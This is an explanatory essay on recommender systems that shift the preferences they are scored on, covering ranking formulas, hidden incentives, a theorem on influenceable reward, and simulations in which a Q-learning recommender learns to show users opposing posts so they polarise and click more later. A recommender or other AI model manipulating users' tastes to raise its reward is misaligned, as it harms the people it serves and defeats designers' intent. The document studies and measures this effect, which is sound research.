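# When Recommenders Change the Preferences They Are Meant to Serve

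## What does it mean to rank a feed by what users prefer?

A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that selects which items from a large set a user sees, and in what order. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines it in much the same words and gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Such programs exist because people write, film and sell far more than anyone could look through. The usual argument for leaving the choice to software is that it follows each user's preferences, for example by showing cookery to people who like cookery.

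What people see influences what they come to like, so a recommender helps form the preferences its owners use to judge it. To see where this becomes a problem, readers need to know roughly how a feed is produced and what "prefer" means at each step.

### How a feed is produced

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the process into four stages. In moderation, the platform removes items that break its rules. Candidate generation then narrows the pool with a quick, rough method, because examining every item carefully would take too long. On YouTube, according to Google's course for developers, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. Ranking gives each remaining candidate a number meant to express the value of showing it to this user at this moment. Re-ranking adjusts the order for other purposes, such as breaking up a run of posts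 from one account. The final list is called a slate.

To rank a feed, a model predicts how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or complain about each candidate post. It bases these predictions on records of behaviour. In *Recommended Selves*, a philosopher's study of how recommenders bear on authenticity, Brown (2026) describes the task as working out how similar users responded to similar posts. The model may also use age, location and social ties, but past behaviour carries the most weight.

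A formula then combines the predictions into one score. In August 2026 the social network X published the weights that it uses for its "For You" feed, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists them. Four of the terms are enough to show the principle:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 5 × P(reply) + 20 × P(copies the link) − 234 × P(report)

P is the predicted probability that this user will respond in this way. Suppose two posts, a celebrity clip and a thread on the history of Venice, compete for the top of the feed. The example below uses X's weights and invented probabilities.

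| Response | Weight | Clip: probability | Clip: adds | History: probability | History: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 20% | 0.100 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 0.5% | 0.025 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.001% | −0.002 |
| Score | | | 0.238 | | 0.163 |

The user is twice as likely to like the history thread, but the clip ranks higher because the formula gives a reply ten times the weight of a like and a copied link forty times. Re-ranking can still reverse this order. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author, which would lower the clip's score to 0.179 but leave it ahead. X also discounts each further post by an author who already has a post in the feed, and that discount would be enough to put the history thread first.

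As Antipov explains, X's weights multiply the probabilities of actions, not counts of them. Reports have a large negative weight because they are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, and a small weight would leave them with no influence at all. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, describes the positive weights as points per action, which would mean that one report wipes out 468 likes. X's developers added a note to rule out this reading.

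These numbers are incomplete and may soon be out of date. X did not release the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Platforms also change their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted about an earlier release of the same company's code. Engagement (likes, comments, shares, watch time and other measured behaviour) is usually only part of the formula. The simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues also subtracts points for a probable fake account, low-quality news or clickbait. But in every version, someone at the company has decided which responses count as signs of preference and how much each one counts.

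### Revealed, stated and reflective preference

Suppose a user watches celebrity clips in bed for forty minutes around midnight. When the app sends her a survey, she gives the same clips two stars out of five. On a Sunday afternoon, with time to think and nothing on the screen, she concludes that she would like to spend those evenings reading history. It is unclear which of these shows what she prefers.

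Her viewing is evidence of a revealed preference, one that an observer infers from what a person does. The notion comes from economics, where choosing one option over another counts as preferring it. Her two stars express a stated preference, which a person reports when someone asks. Her Sunday conclusion is a reflective preference, one that she holds after considering the matter with time and information. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this last kind "idealized", and list the conditions that writers commonly attach to it: rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time. (Should she also wish that she did not enjoy the clips, that would be a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have.)

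Commercial recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences. Franklin and colleagues say that designers have widely given up systems built on users' ratings, because ratings predicted behaviour less well. This is unsurprising, since past behaviour has an advantage over users' opinions when the test is how well each predicts what users will do next.

Behaviour is nevertheless a poor guide to what someone values, because the same logged behaviour can have different explanations. Brown imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may merely have been eye-catching, in which case the user might have no preference between the two, prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want a third kind. The user may have watched the video because they hated it. Or a spouse may have come in and started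 talking, and nobody was watching.

Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that one cannot learn both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it from observation alone, without assumptions about what counts as acting well. The midnight viewer may love clips and be getting what she wants, or she may want history and have little self-control at that hour. Her forty minutes fit both descriptions equally well. To choose between them, an engineer must make an assumption that no amount of viewing data can supply.

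The other two kinds of preference also have problems. People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway the answer. The conditions that define reflection are open to dispute. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional and hurried parts of life, so what someone prefers on a calm Sunday afternoon does not automatically count for more than what they prefer at midnight. We therefore can't assume that the history books are her real preference and the clips a malfunction. Asking about her preferences in three ways has produced three answers, and a recommender that ranks "by preference" has to use one of them, or some mixture, as its target. The target is the quantity that the recommender's makers train it to increase.

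### Reward, policy and horizon

So far the recommender has scored one post at a time. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of choices, where early choices can affect the results of later ones. After each choice, the system observes the result and receives a number called the reward, which might be the minutes a user watched. Over many rounds it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the item or slate of items to show in each situation (this user, this viewing history, this time of night). Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible.

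How far ahead the sum runs is the optimisation horizon. A common way to write the sum is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward from the next item, r₂ the reward from the one after, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, everything after the first term vanishes. The result is a myopic recommender, which considers only the reward from the next item or slate. With γ close to 1, rewards many steps away count for nearly as much as the next one.

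A myopic recommender and one that counts later nights can make different choices. Suppose that if the midnight viewer is shown a clip, she will watch for 10 minutes tonight and 5 minutes on each of the next two nights. If she is shown the first episode of a history series, she will watch for 7 minutes tonight and 9 minutes on each of the next two nights. The myopic recommender shows the clip, since 10 is more than 7. One that counts all three nights equally shows the series, since it leads to 25 minutes of watching in total and the clip leads to 20.

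The longer horizon has served her fairly well here, and companies have ordinary reasons to look past the next click. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of a monotonous feed, which may be more engaging in the short term but still spoil the platform for its users over time. Each term in X's published formula is a response to the post being ranked, so the formula is short-term in form, though a company can choose its weights with next year's audience in mind.

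The sum includes the minutes watched but not the reasons for watching. The viewer may return on the second night because the series is good, or because the first episode left her with a craving she did not have before, and 9 minutes count as 9 minutes either way. With a long horizon, training can exploit an item's effects on the user. This is the basis for the argument that training on engagement can reward a system for changing its users.

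### Four explanations of one trend

It is hard to tell from a platform's records whether users have changed. Suppose the share of watch time spent on celebrity clips rises from 50 to 63 per cent over a year. At least four things could have happened.

The system may have learned a taste its users already had. A year ago it had little data about them and showed them a wide mix of clips. Now it shows them clips they would have watched from the start.

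Or the users' taste may have changed. After seeing many clips and starting to follow the people in them, they may now want clips more than they did before.

A third possibility is that users' beliefs have changed but their taste has not. The midnight viewer searched twice for history programmes, found no good ones, and concluded that the app had none, so she taps on what is there. If the app showed her a decent list of them, she would drop the clips. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge that "preference" in the research literature often covers beliefs about the world as well as tastes.

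Finally, the average preference can shift without any individual changing. In a group of a hundred users who all watch for the same length of time, suppose fifty are clip fans, who spend 80 per cent of that time on clips, and fifty are history fans, who spend 20 per cent of it on clips. The average share for clips is 50 per cent. If thirty of the history fans get bored and leave, the average among the remaining seventy users is 63 per cent, even though each of them watches the same things as before.

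In principle, an investigator can separate these explanations. Following the same people through the year removes the effect of departures. Offering them an identical menu at the start and at the end, outside the ranked feed, removes the effect of better targeting, and telling them plainly what the app contains corrects mistaken beliefs. Any difference that remains is a change in taste. The recommender may not have caused it, since people grow older and fashions change, so the investigator also needs a baseline for how the same preferences would have changed under some other way of choosing items. An induced preference shift is a change in taste that would not have happened, or not in that form, without the recommender's choices.

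Day-to-day logs contain none of these comparisons. Ashton and Franklin observe that once a system keeps retraining on its users' behaviour, it becomes hard to tell whether it has learned about them, they have changed, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A further psychological complication is that people do what they like but also come to like things because they do them.

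Even perfect records might not give a clear answer in some cases. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix had suggested more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. The recommendations may have responded to something already true of her, or they may have helped to bring it about. Brown thinks a feed can prompt a question that the person then answers for herself. He also accepts, following work in psychology, that people construct some preferences only when something elicits them. Learning such a preference may be the same event as forming it.

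### A target that moves

Most tests rely on the assumption that measuring something doesn't change it. We can judge a weather forecaster by whether it rains because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. If forecasts could cause rain, a perfect record would be little evidence of the forecaster's skill.

A recommender influences the preferences it is meant to match. Write θₜ for a user's preferences at time t and aₜ for the slate she sees. The score depends on how well the two match, but her next preferences, θₜ₊₁, depend partly on aₜ. The score can therefore rise because the slates come closer to her preferences or because her preferences shift toward slates that are easy to supply, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. If θ stayed fixed, or changed only for reasons unconnected with the feed, the score could rise only through better slates, and a rising score would be good evidence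 that the recommender served her better.

Ranking by a different kind of preference does not help by itself, because the feed can change every kind. Suppose that after a year the midnight viewer watches clips for an hour instead of forty minutes, gives them four stars instead of two, and on a quiet Sunday no longer thinks of history at all. Her revealed, stated and reflective preferences now agree, and the feed has improved by each measure. Even her reflective preferences depend partly on the feed, because people reflect with the ideas and examples they have come across, and many of hers have come from the app.

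## Why would a recommender gain by changing its users' preferences?

The best-known answer comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019). Companies typically design social media algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items she sees. Russell argues that the way to do this is to change users' preferences so that their clicks are easier to predict, rather than to show them what they already like. The system can then show them items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

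We need field evidence to know whether real feeds have had such effects. We can check the explanation of the mechanism in theory, and it needs some correction.

### Predictable users and profitable users

Some recommenders score higher when their users are more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score can rise because its predictions get better or because its users become easier to predict. But Russell's recommender maximises clicks, and predictable users don't always click more. A user who ignores every recommendation is perfectly predictable, since "no click" is always the right forecast, but she adds nothing to that system's score.

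A user's predictability helps a click-maximising system only when it helps the system find items that the user will click. Suppose two users would each click on 30 per cent of the items in a catalogue. The first has a 30 per cent chance of clicking on any given item. The second clicks on every history item and nothing else, and history makes up 30 per cent of the catalogue. A system that knows the second user's taste can show only history and get a hundred clicks per hundred items, whereas no ranking can get more than about 30 from the first user.

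A recommender gains more from a user's preferences when she acts on them predictably. It also gains more when they are strong, since a history fan who clicks on every history item brings in more clicks than one who clicks on half of them. There also has to be enough content that suits those preferences. Russell remarks that there may be articles that die-hard centrists are likely to click on, but that it is hard to imagine what they would be. A centrist's opinions may be as easy to predict as anyone's, but she will bring in few clicks if hardly anyone produces articles she wants to read. Someone devoted to Venetian glassmaking would also bring in few clicks, because she would soon run out of videos on it.

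A safer version of Russell's claim is that a system which maximises clicks gains by moving users towards preferences it can satisfy often, from a large supply of content. Extreme political views may well be preferences of this kind, but we can't conclude that just because they are predictable.

### When a change pays for itself

Changing a user's preferences usually takes time, and the system may earn less in the meantime. Suppose a user initially clicks on varied news 30 per cent of the time and on outrage clips 20 per cent of the time. After she has seen ten outrage clips, she clicks on them 50 per cent of the time from then on. One policy always shows her varied news, and the other, the shifting policy, always shows her outrage clips.

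| Items shown | Varied news: expected clicks | Shifting policy: expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 |
| 100 | 30 | 47 |

The first ten outrage clips cost the system one click, because it gives up ten chances at 30 per cent for ten chances at 20 per cent. Every later clip brings in 0.2 clicks more than varied news would have done, so five of them repay the cost, and the policies tie at 15 items. More generally, let k be the number of items it takes to change her, v her click rate for varied news, and b and a her click rates for outrage clips before and after the change. If a is greater than v, the tie comes at

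N = k(a − b) / (a − v)

which here is 10 × 0.3 / 0.2 = 15. If the ten clips had raised her rate only to 35 per cent, the tie would have come at 30 items. At 30 per cent or below it would never come.

A recommender that discounts later clicks gains by shifting its users' preferences only if its discount factor, γ, is high enough. Over an unlimited run of items, the shifting policy earns more discounted clicks when 0.2 + 0.3γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.3, which requires a γ of at least about 0.9. A myopic recommender, which counts only the immediate click, never shows the first outrage clip.

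The change also makes this user harder to predict. A forecast of "no click" for every item of varied news will be right 70 per cent of the time, but for outrage clips after the change, the best possible forecast is right only half the time. The change would therefore lower the score of a recommender judged on accuracy, even though it benefits one that maximises clicks.

### The general result

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a theorem that generalises this break-even point. In their model, the person who evaluates the system's actions can change, and those actions can cause the change. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In the theorem, the user starts with one reward function, θ, and can acquire one other, θ′. The system can cause this switch by taking a particular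 action in a situation it can reach, and nothing can reverse it. The number of possible situations is finite, and chance plays no part in what follows from an action. The reward at each step comes from the user's reward function at that step, just as a click reflects the user's tastes at the time.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average reward per step, over an endless run, of a system that follows policy π from situation s with a user whose reward function is θ:

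r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (1/h) × (total reward over the first h steps), as h → ∞

Let s₀ be the starting situation, s′ the situation just after the switch, and π₀ any policy that never makes the switch. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ) > ε

where the maximum runs over all the policies π₀. Then there is a horizon beyond which every policy that maximises total reward changes the user. In words: if the system can do even slightly better per step with the changed user than it could ever do with the unchanged one, then over a long enough horizon its best policy is to change her.

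The proof works like the arithmetic above. Reaching and making the switch takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is also fixed. The advantage afterwards grows with the number of steps, so it eventually exceeds that loss. The outrage example fits if we count expected clicks as the reward, record in the "situation" how many outrage clips the user has seen, and treat the tenth clip as the irreversible action. The gap between the averages is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

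The theorem applies only when the horizon is long enough, which could mean 15 items or 15 years, and a real system may not plan that far ahead. Its condition also fails if the user tires of what she has come to like. Carroll and colleagues work through a case where leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 at every step, while influencing her gives −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, then one less at each later step. Influencing her is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Rewards would follow a similar pattern if an outrage habit ended in exhaustion, and a system with a long enough horizon would have reason not to start the habit.

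A higher total also doesn't mean that the changed user is getting what she wants. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person has two possible states of mind, and in both she would rather the system did nothing.

| Her state of mind | Value she puts on inaction | Value she puts on interference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 0 |
| Altered | 25 | 20 |

Interference puts her in the altered state for the next step, and inaction returns her to the ordinary one. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while interfering twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the total will therefore interfere, against the wishes of both versions of her, because the altered version rates everything higher. Similarly, a user who had come to click more on everything would raise a feed's engagement figures whether or not she thought the feed had improved.

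### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A system can change who its users are as well as what each user prefers. Krueger and colleagues call both kinds of change auto-induced distributional shift. A distributional shift is a change over time in the mix of data that a system receives, and it is auto-induced when the system's own behaviour causes it. If engineers train a crash-prediction program on summer data and then use it on snowy roads, its data have shifted, but the weather caused the shift, not the program. A media outlet causes an auto-induced shift in its audience when it publishes inflammatory stories that attract readers with extreme views and put off moderates.

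Whether a recommender changes its users or replaces them affects which scores can rise. Suppose ten users click on half of the items they see and ten others click on a tenth. If each user sees 100 items, the group makes 600 clicks, and the average click rate is 30 per cent. If the feed drives the second ten away, the rate rises to 50 per cent, but total clicks fall to 500. A system that maximises the click rate therefore gains from the departures, while one that maximises total clicks loses.

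Krueger and colleagues object to such shifts when they raise the score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a news recommender might get better results by changing its readers instead of learning what its existing readers are interested in. The researchers do not consider shifts bad in themselves, since a device that warns drivers of an imminent collision is meant to make its own predictions false by getting them to brake.

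They then distinguish three meanings of "the system has an incentive to change users". An incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would show the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

In the outrage example, the incentive is present whenever the score covers more than 15 items. It stays hidden from a recommender whose training takes account only of the next click, because nothing in that training connects the tenth clip with the eleventh. Engineers can reveal it without meaning to. If they run several copies of such a recommender side by side, and every so often replace the copies that have earned the fewest clicks with duplicates of those that have earned the most, then a copy that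 happens to have shifted its users is more likely to survive. Each copy still learns only from the next click, but the selection between copies depends on results over a longer period. (How far training can reliably hide the incentive is a question about myopic methods, which have complications of their own.)

A recommender may not act on a revealed incentive. Krueger and colleagues mention that the behaviour may be too hard to learn, or that other ways of raising the score may outweigh it. The forum user zdgroff (2021) raised both points against Russell in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* They argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be hard to distinguish from noise, and that this gain would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they are already likely to click on.

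In the outrage example, noise could easily hide the gain from shifting users' preferences. The shifting policy earns one extra click over 20 items, but the number of clicks in a run of that length typically varies by about two in either direction by chance alone. A learner that tried the two kinds of item at random would also open with ten outrage clips only about once in a thousand runs. A small website might never find the pattern. This is less of an obstacle for a platform with millions of users, which can average over many runs, though it has far more than two kinds of item to try. We can therefore conclude from the objection that a recommender may fail to pursue the incentive, but we can conclude little about how often this happens.

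### A path through the user

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) locate the incentive in a causal diagram, where an arrow from one quantity to another means the first can affect the second. At each step the system receives a record of the user's recent behaviour and selects an item. The user's response is added to the record, and the reward depends on the record.

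That is not quite enough, because users with identical records can have different interests. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's example, Alice has clicked on three articles about student politics out of interest, and Bob on the same three because his friends were in the cover photos, so Alice is more likely to click on one about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a further quantity for the interests that the record does not show. An arrow runs from these hidden interests to the user's next response, and another runs to them from the items she has already seen. The item shown now has two routes to reward:

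item shown → click → reward

item shown → hidden interests → later clicks → later reward

Designers want the system to use the direct route, by finding items that the user will click. Kasirzadeh and Evans worry about the route through the user's hidden interests. They say the system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a quantity when that quantity lies on a path from the system's decision to its reward, so that the decision can change the expected reward through it. The user's hidden interests lie on such a path.

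This condition is easy to meet. It requires only that the system be able to affect its reward through the user, not that any particular change to the user would yield more reward than the alternatives. If ten outrage clips raised the click rate from 20 to 25 per cent, the condition would be met, but varied news at 30 per cent would still get more clicks. When a change would also yield more reward than the alternatives, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that the system has an instrumental goal to bring it about, and that user tampering is "learnable". They define user tampering as manipulating a user's opinions through recommendations as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. The system changes the user but leaves the reward formula intact, so a click counts for as much after the change as before.

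Kasirzadeh and Evans stress that even then, a learner will not necessarily acquire the behaviour. They propose a counterfactual test to tell whether it has. The test compares the policy π that the system has learned with the policy π′ that the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. The system exploits user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one situation.

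Three versions of the outrage example, each over 20 items, show how the test works. Varied news earns 6 clicks in each version, and we assume the learner finds the best policy.

| Outrage click rate, before → after ten clips | Best policy | Best policy if clips changed nobody | Exploits tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 50% | Outrage (7 clicks) | Varied news (outrage would earn 4) | Yes |
| 35% → 50% | Outrage (8.5 clicks) | Outrage (7 clicks) | No |
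| 20% → 25% | Varied news (outrage would earn 4.5) | Varied news (outrage would earn 4) | No |

When outrage clips start at 35 per cent, the system shows them because they get the most clicks now. The user changes as much as she does when they start at 20 per cent, but that change is not why the system shows the clips. The writer of a reply to zdgroff suggests that real platforms are more likely to work this way, guessing that training would select the same system even if extreme political content didn't change people's views, because such content also gets clicks in the short term. If so, Russell could be right about the effect on users but wrong about why it happens.

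The difference may not matter much to the user, but it matters to an engineer, because shortening the horizon would remove the outrage clips if they start at 20 per cent but not if they start at 35. Carroll and colleagues deliberately use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy for that objective makes their preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. This includes side effects, so even an objective that rewarded a system only for acting at random would qualify if random recommendations happened to change people's preferences.

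An investigator using this test would need many runs in each kind of world before attributing a difference in policies to users' changing preferences, because many training methods involve chance and can produce different policies even in the same world. The test also doesn't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones. Suppose a music service plays a listener some accessible jazz because people who start there come to love the difficult records. It would have no reason to do this in a world where listening never altered anyone's taste. The service therefore exploits "tampering" by the formal definition, even though the definition doesn't require the wrong that the word suggests.

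The system also doesn't need to intend to change its users. If opening with ten outrage clips scores higher, training can arrive at a policy that does so, even if no part of the system represents the user as having a mind and nobody at the company has thought of changing her. Russell writes that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind "like any rational entity", which can sound as if it had formed a plan, but it need not have one. One of the commenters on zdgroff's question similarly argued that if changing users is a good way to improve the score, it doesn't matter whether the model does it intentionally.

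The counterfactual test requires training the system a second time, on users whose preferences recommendations cannot affect. No company has such users, but a programmer can simulate them.

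## Do recommenders learn to shift preferences in simulation?

In several published simulations, recommenders do learn to shift users' preferences. A programmer writes two rules for each simulated user. One sets the chance that she clicks on each item, and the other sets how her tastes change after she sees it. These experiments can show whether a training method finds a way to increase reward by changing users who follow those rules, but not whether real people follow them. For each experiment, we therefore need to separate what the programmers put in from what the algorithm found.

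### Tests for short-sighted learners

Engineers can tune a program's settings by population-based training, in which they repeatedly replace the worst copies of the program with duplicates of the best. Krueger and colleagues built two small "unit tests" to see whether this method changes what a program learns. In each test, a learner can make a sacrifice now to improve its score later, and it passes if it doesn't. The tests involve no users and are deliberately so simple that a learner with any reason to make the sacrifice should learn to do so.

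In the first test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, A and B, which both average zero. Its penalty is the sum of the squared errors, so the best prediction at any single step is zero for both. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly zero at the next step. If A and B otherwise have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average penalty of 2 per step. Always predicting zero for A and just over 0.5 for B raises the penalty for B from 1 to about 1.25 but eliminates the penalty for A, so the total falls to about 1.25.

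The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A program that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, to 0, so the program should defect. Defecting passes the test because cooperating represents any investment in later reward, such as the ten outrage clips in the earlier example.

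Programs passed both tests almost every time with ordinary training. When the penalty and reward were the same but training was population-based, they often failed, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent.

The longer time horizon that comes with selection between copies can't be the whole explanation, because programs also failed when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation, since a program that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the step before, which tends to make its current reward higher. A program that switches to defection earns 0.5 once and −0.5 from then on, so programs that keep cooperating soon outscore it.

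A similar correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it. Krueger and colleagues ran it with γ at 0 and no selection between copies, and in 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated. The program usually repeated its last move, so most of its evidence about cooperation came from steps where it had also cooperated before. These failures occurred only with a contrived start, which included one artificial memory of a defection. Otherwise, the program always learned to defect. Still, the failures show that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

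Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the benefit of any sacrifice. If a recommender showed a user outrage clips to make her click more later, another recommender would get those clicks. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent.

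### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of her page, and she clicks on something. Users of her type then visit more often if the top article interests her, and less often if she dislikes it. Seeing the top article also raises her type's interest in articles of that kind, whether or not she clicks on it.

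The recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without population-based training. With this training, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests moved faster and further.

Interests would have drifted under any recommender, because the second rule makes them drift. The experiment found a difference between training methods. A program that learns faster might cause more drift because it predicts better, so Krueger and colleagues also compared programs at equal levels of accuracy. Population-based training was still associated with more drift above 60 per cent accuracy, but with less drift below that level. They take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the effect. The general pattern held as long as the user types started out about equally common and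 the audience changed faster than its interests did.

Context swapping did not work in the news service. It had little effect on the drift under population-based training, and it hampered learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable here because the copies of the audience become different from one another, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. Real groups of users differ from the start, so a platform that rotated its recommenders among them would probably have the same problem.

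### Polarise first, serve later

The news service rewarded drift that was happening anyway. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a recommender would learn a strategy that requires several costly steps first. Their system recommends 30 political posts to a user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. It earns 1 for each click. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

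| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a polarising effect into their simulation. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent. Right-wing users respond to left-wing posts in the same way. Centrist users do not change.

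Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Four right-wing posts then raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40 per cent to 48, 58, 69 and finally 75. Those four posts bring in an average of 0.4 clicks between them, but the 26 left-wing posts that follow can bring in 19.5. Showing her left-wing posts throughout would bring in 12. By the break-even formula for the outrage clips, the detour has brought in more clicks in total from the eighth post onwards.

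Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on these users, and it found a strategy of this kind. For about the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses indicated which kind of user they were. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on. For the rest of the session it showed them mainly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users and gave the centrist what he had liked from the start. The same phases appeared with four users who were not in the training data, and retraining the system produced much the same policy.

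The centrist serves as a rough control. The system showed many opposing posts only to users whom such posts changed, which suggests that it showed the posts because of the change. To apply their counterfactual test in full, Kasirzadeh and Evans would also have to retrain the system with the polarising effect switched off.

The experiment used a simple form of Q-learning because, with enough training, it provably converges on the best policy. Large platforms need versions built on neural networks, which have no such guarantee. The experiment is therefore good evidence that polarising these simulated users increased the recommender's reward and that a learner could discover this without instructions, but weaker evidence that a full-sized system would discover it among millions of items.

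It is also unclear how much the strategy gained. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude rule that recommends posts at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the highest click rate. The crude rule earned similar rewards, and they conclude that the system learned to polarise users even though safer policies would have done about as well. But ten random posts include about three from the opposing source. If the factor is 1.2, three such posts take the strong-left user from 40 to 69 per cent. The crude rule therefore polarises users by accident and then benefits from it, as Kasirzadeh and Evans partly acknowledge, so we can't tell from the comparison what a recommender would lose by leaving users as they were.

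The evidence for the polarising effect is mixed. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on work by Bail and colleagues (2018), who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), contrasts this with an experiment by Levy (2021), who gave Facebook users incentives to "like" partisan news outlets and found that exposure to the other side reduced polarisation. The findings may be compatible, because Bail and colleagues measured the distance between people's opinions, while Levy measured their dislike and distrust of the other side. The simulation assumes that a single opposing post makes a user more likely to click on posts from her own side. This is more specific than either finding, since a user's views can harden without her wanting to read more about them.

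Sparr built a simulation with a different response rule. Each user has a belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right). A post fairly close to a user's belief moves her belief towards the post, and a post more than 1 away moves it in the opposite direction. She is less likely to click on distant posts, and she may leave the platform if the recommendations are poor. Sparr trained three systems and tested them on 1,000 users.

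| The system earned a reward for clicks on | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Any post | 60% | 15% |
| Far-left and far-right posts only | 59% | 18% |
| Moderate posts only | 51% | 23% |

The second system drove users to the extremes, as its reward encouraged it to, but gained no clicks by doing so. A hand-written rule that sampled each user's tastes for 25 posts and then served her favourite category did as well as any of the systems, at 61 per cent. Under the simulation's rule for how users respond, a system that maximised clicks would therefore have gained little by polarising users, but an owner with political reasons for polarising them could have done so with almost no loss of clicks.

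### Shifts without any planning

*Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) notes that even myopic recommenders, which gain nothing by planning to change their users, can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in preferences. This can happen simply because people come to like what they see. The paper's own simulation concerns a way to penalise such shifts.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, give a simple rule for this. They represent a user's tastes at time t as an arrow pₜ of length 1, and an item as another such arrow, q. The user's affinity for the item, written pₜ · q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After she sees the item, her tastes become

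pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + η (pₜ · q) q, rescaled to length 1

where η (eta) sets how strongly items affect her. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

Suppose the midnight viewer has an affinity of 0.6 for celebrity clips and 0.8 for history, η is 0.5, and the app shows her only celebrity clips. Each clip multiplies her affinity for celebrity clips by 1.5, and rescaling then shrinks both affinities.

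| Clips seen | Affinity for clips | Affinity for history |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

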